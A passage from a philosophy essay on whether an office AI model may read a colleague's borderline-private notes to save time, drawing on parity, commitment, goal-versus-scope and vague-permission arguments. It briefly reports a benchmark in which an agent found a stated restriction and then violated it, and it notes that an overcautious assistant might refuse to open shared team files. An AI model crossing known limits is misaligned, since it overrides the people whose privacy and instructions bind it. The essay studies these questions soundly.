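A policy nevertheless protects Nina better than a commitment would. Chang contrasts commitment with *resolute choice*, in which someone follows a plan that takes account of her past choices and binds her later ones. A commitment isn't binding in this way, and in Chang's example, someone who commits to building a life with George can undo the commitment a moment later. Nina might likewise commit to her colleagues' privacy when 30 minutes are at stake, then drop the commitment before the next case, where the saving is 25 minutes. Following a fixed plan is enough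 to avoid losing the five minutes, and software can do that without having a will.

But a fixed figure always ranks one option above the other, even when they are on a par. According to Cherwell, Chang holds that forcing a ranking in such cases distorts value, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. This objection is stronger against a figure that a developer sets for every customer than against one that Nina and Omar's team chooses for itself.

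*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports Chang's view that machines can never make commitments of their own. In the interview with Cherwell (2026), the claim is that machines cannot make commitments *for us*. The second claim is easier to defend. Parity is a relation between options, so its existence does not show which beings have a will. Even if a future AI system could commit itself, it would create reasons for itself. If the assistant committed itself to saving time, it might have a new reason to read the notes, but Nina would not, and Omar would have no less reason to object.

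Under Chang's Parity Framework, the assistant would pass the choice to a person, which raises a different problem if that person is Nina. When she chooses her own career, she bears most of the burden of her commitment. Here she could make reading the notes the better option by committing to working faster, but the burden would fall on Omar. It would be strange if she could change what may be done with his notes by an act of will, without asking him.

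Chang needs some limit on commitments that burden other people. She could say that a commitment adds to Nina's reasons and takes nothing away from Omar's, but adding weight to speed has the same effect on the ranking as taking weight away from privacy. A commitment to respect colleagues' privacy is easier to accept, since Nina gives up only her own time.

Chang points out that a promise depends on another person's uptake, while a person makes a commitment alone. Like a promise, Omar's consent holds between people, which is why he can make it acceptable for the assistant to read his notes and Nina cannot. The whole team might commit to a figure together, as Chang lets a hiring committee commit to productivity. If Omar takes part and agrees, his objection disappears, but then his agreement explains why the assistant may read his notes, and the commitment is unnecessary.

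The assistant can also pick an option arbitrarily, without committing to it. Wang grants that this may be easy for an AI agent. When only a few minutes of Nina's time are at stake, picking may be good enough if the assistant picks consistently, but Omar still has a claim to be asked.

### Intrusion as something forbidden

In the calculations so far, a large enough time saving can always outweigh an intrusion. Many people think privacy does not work like this. For example, a rule against reading colleagues' private notes would not normally include an exception for saving 45 minutes.

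Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, makes a similar distinction between a worker's *goal* and the *scope* of the work. An electrician's goal is to repair the wiring in a customer's home. The scope limits what the electrician may do, and sometimes even think about, to reach that goal. An electrician may not sneak into the house to unplug a heater, even if this would prevent electrical problems. Critch thinks it is a mistake to combine goal and scope in a single objective function. Valuing an intrusion at 20 to 40 minutes does this, because it turns a limit on the assistant's work into one more quantity to trade off.

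If intrusion is forbidden, the assistant may read the notes if and only if they are not private. Since it is borderline whether they are private, it is also borderline whether the assistant may read them, whether doing so saves 5 minutes or 45. For savings below 40 minutes, weighing the intrusion against the time saved also gave a borderline result. Above 40 minutes, reading is still definitely better by that earlier calculation, but it is no longer definitely permissible.

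Broome's test does not apply to this version of the case, because betterness no longer fully determines what the assistant ought to do. One could try to include the prohibition in the goodness of the options, as Broome does with the duties of Sartre's student, by treating an intrusion as equivalent to a very large loss of time, such as 10,000 minutes. Whether the assistant may read the notes would then be borderline for any time saving an office is likely to offer one person.

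But treating an intrusion as very bad is still different from prohibiting it. If reading the notes would save one minute for each of 20,000 employees, the total saving would outweigh an intrusion as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, and reading would be definitely better. Small gains to many people would not override a prohibition. The two views also differ if the assistant could prevent two similar intrusions by committing one. It should intrude if all that matters is how bad the intrusions are in total, but it may not if intruding is forbidden.

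Li and colleagues' scoring of agents resembles a prohibition. An attempt that includes a harmful action counts as unsafe however much useful work the agent also does, and one unsafe attempt in five fails the task. Stopping to ask the user counts as safe if the agent has done no harm beforehand. This works well for clear boundaries, which current agents often ignore. On half of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed, it had found the relevant restriction and then violated it. But the scoring requires a verdict on each action. Three people who reviewed a sample of attempts agreed with one another 93.3% of the time on average, and Li and colleagues accept that practitioners may disagree about some cases. If Omar's notes are borderline private, a reviewer who counts reading them as harmful and one who does not may both be judging acceptably.

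#### Vague permission

If intrusion is forbidden, Dougherty's notion of vague permissibility applies. If the assistant's instructions forbid it to read "private" notes, what they permit is as vague as the word "private". The assistant may learn that the word does not settle Omar's case, but it must still decide what to do.

However, reading the notes breaks the rule on every sharpening that counts them as private, while waiting and asking Omar break it on none. If the only aim is to avoid breaking the rule, the assistant should never read borderline notes without asking, no matter how much that would save.

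That policy is cautious, but it is hard to apply strictly because the line between notes that are definitely not private and notes that are borderline is itself vague. An assistant that also avoided every note that might be borderline might refuse to open much of a shared folder that the team set up so people could read one another's work.

Ordinary boundaries also allow some trivial crossings. In Critch's example, an electrician overhears a customer discussing a television series on the phone and joins in with a joke. The joke is outside the scope of the work, but the customer has no reason to complain to the company. Using a broken thermostat to send messages from the customer's email account would be a serious violation, even though it involved electrical equipment.

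At the other extreme, most people would allow an intrusion in an emergency. If Omar's notes contained the code for a locked room in which someone had collapsed, the assistant should read them even if they were definitely private. A prohibition that allows such exceptions needs a threshold for how much must be at stake, and that threshold is probably vague, like the number of strangers a person may leave to die to save a friend. So a moderate prohibition still leaves a vague trade-off between benefit and intrusion, but moves it from cases where minutes are at stake to emergencies. This is useful because an office assistant will face far fewer emergencies.

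The prohibition also changes the verdict on the two choices at 30 and 25 minutes. Suppose the assistant may always leave Nina to wait, even when it may also read the notes. Then it did nothing wrong on the sharpenings where the notes are not private, but on the others it acted wrongly when it read the second set. It is now only borderline whether it did anything impermissible, although its choices were definitely worse for Nina than the reverse pattern, which would have saved her five more minutes, and no better for Omar.

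The team can remove much of this vagueness by agreement, as Dougherty's neighbours did with their parties. If Omar and his colleagues all accept that assistants may read anything in the folder its author has not marked private, Omar gives up his claim to keep his unmarked notes to himself, and the assistant may definitely read them, even to save five minutes.
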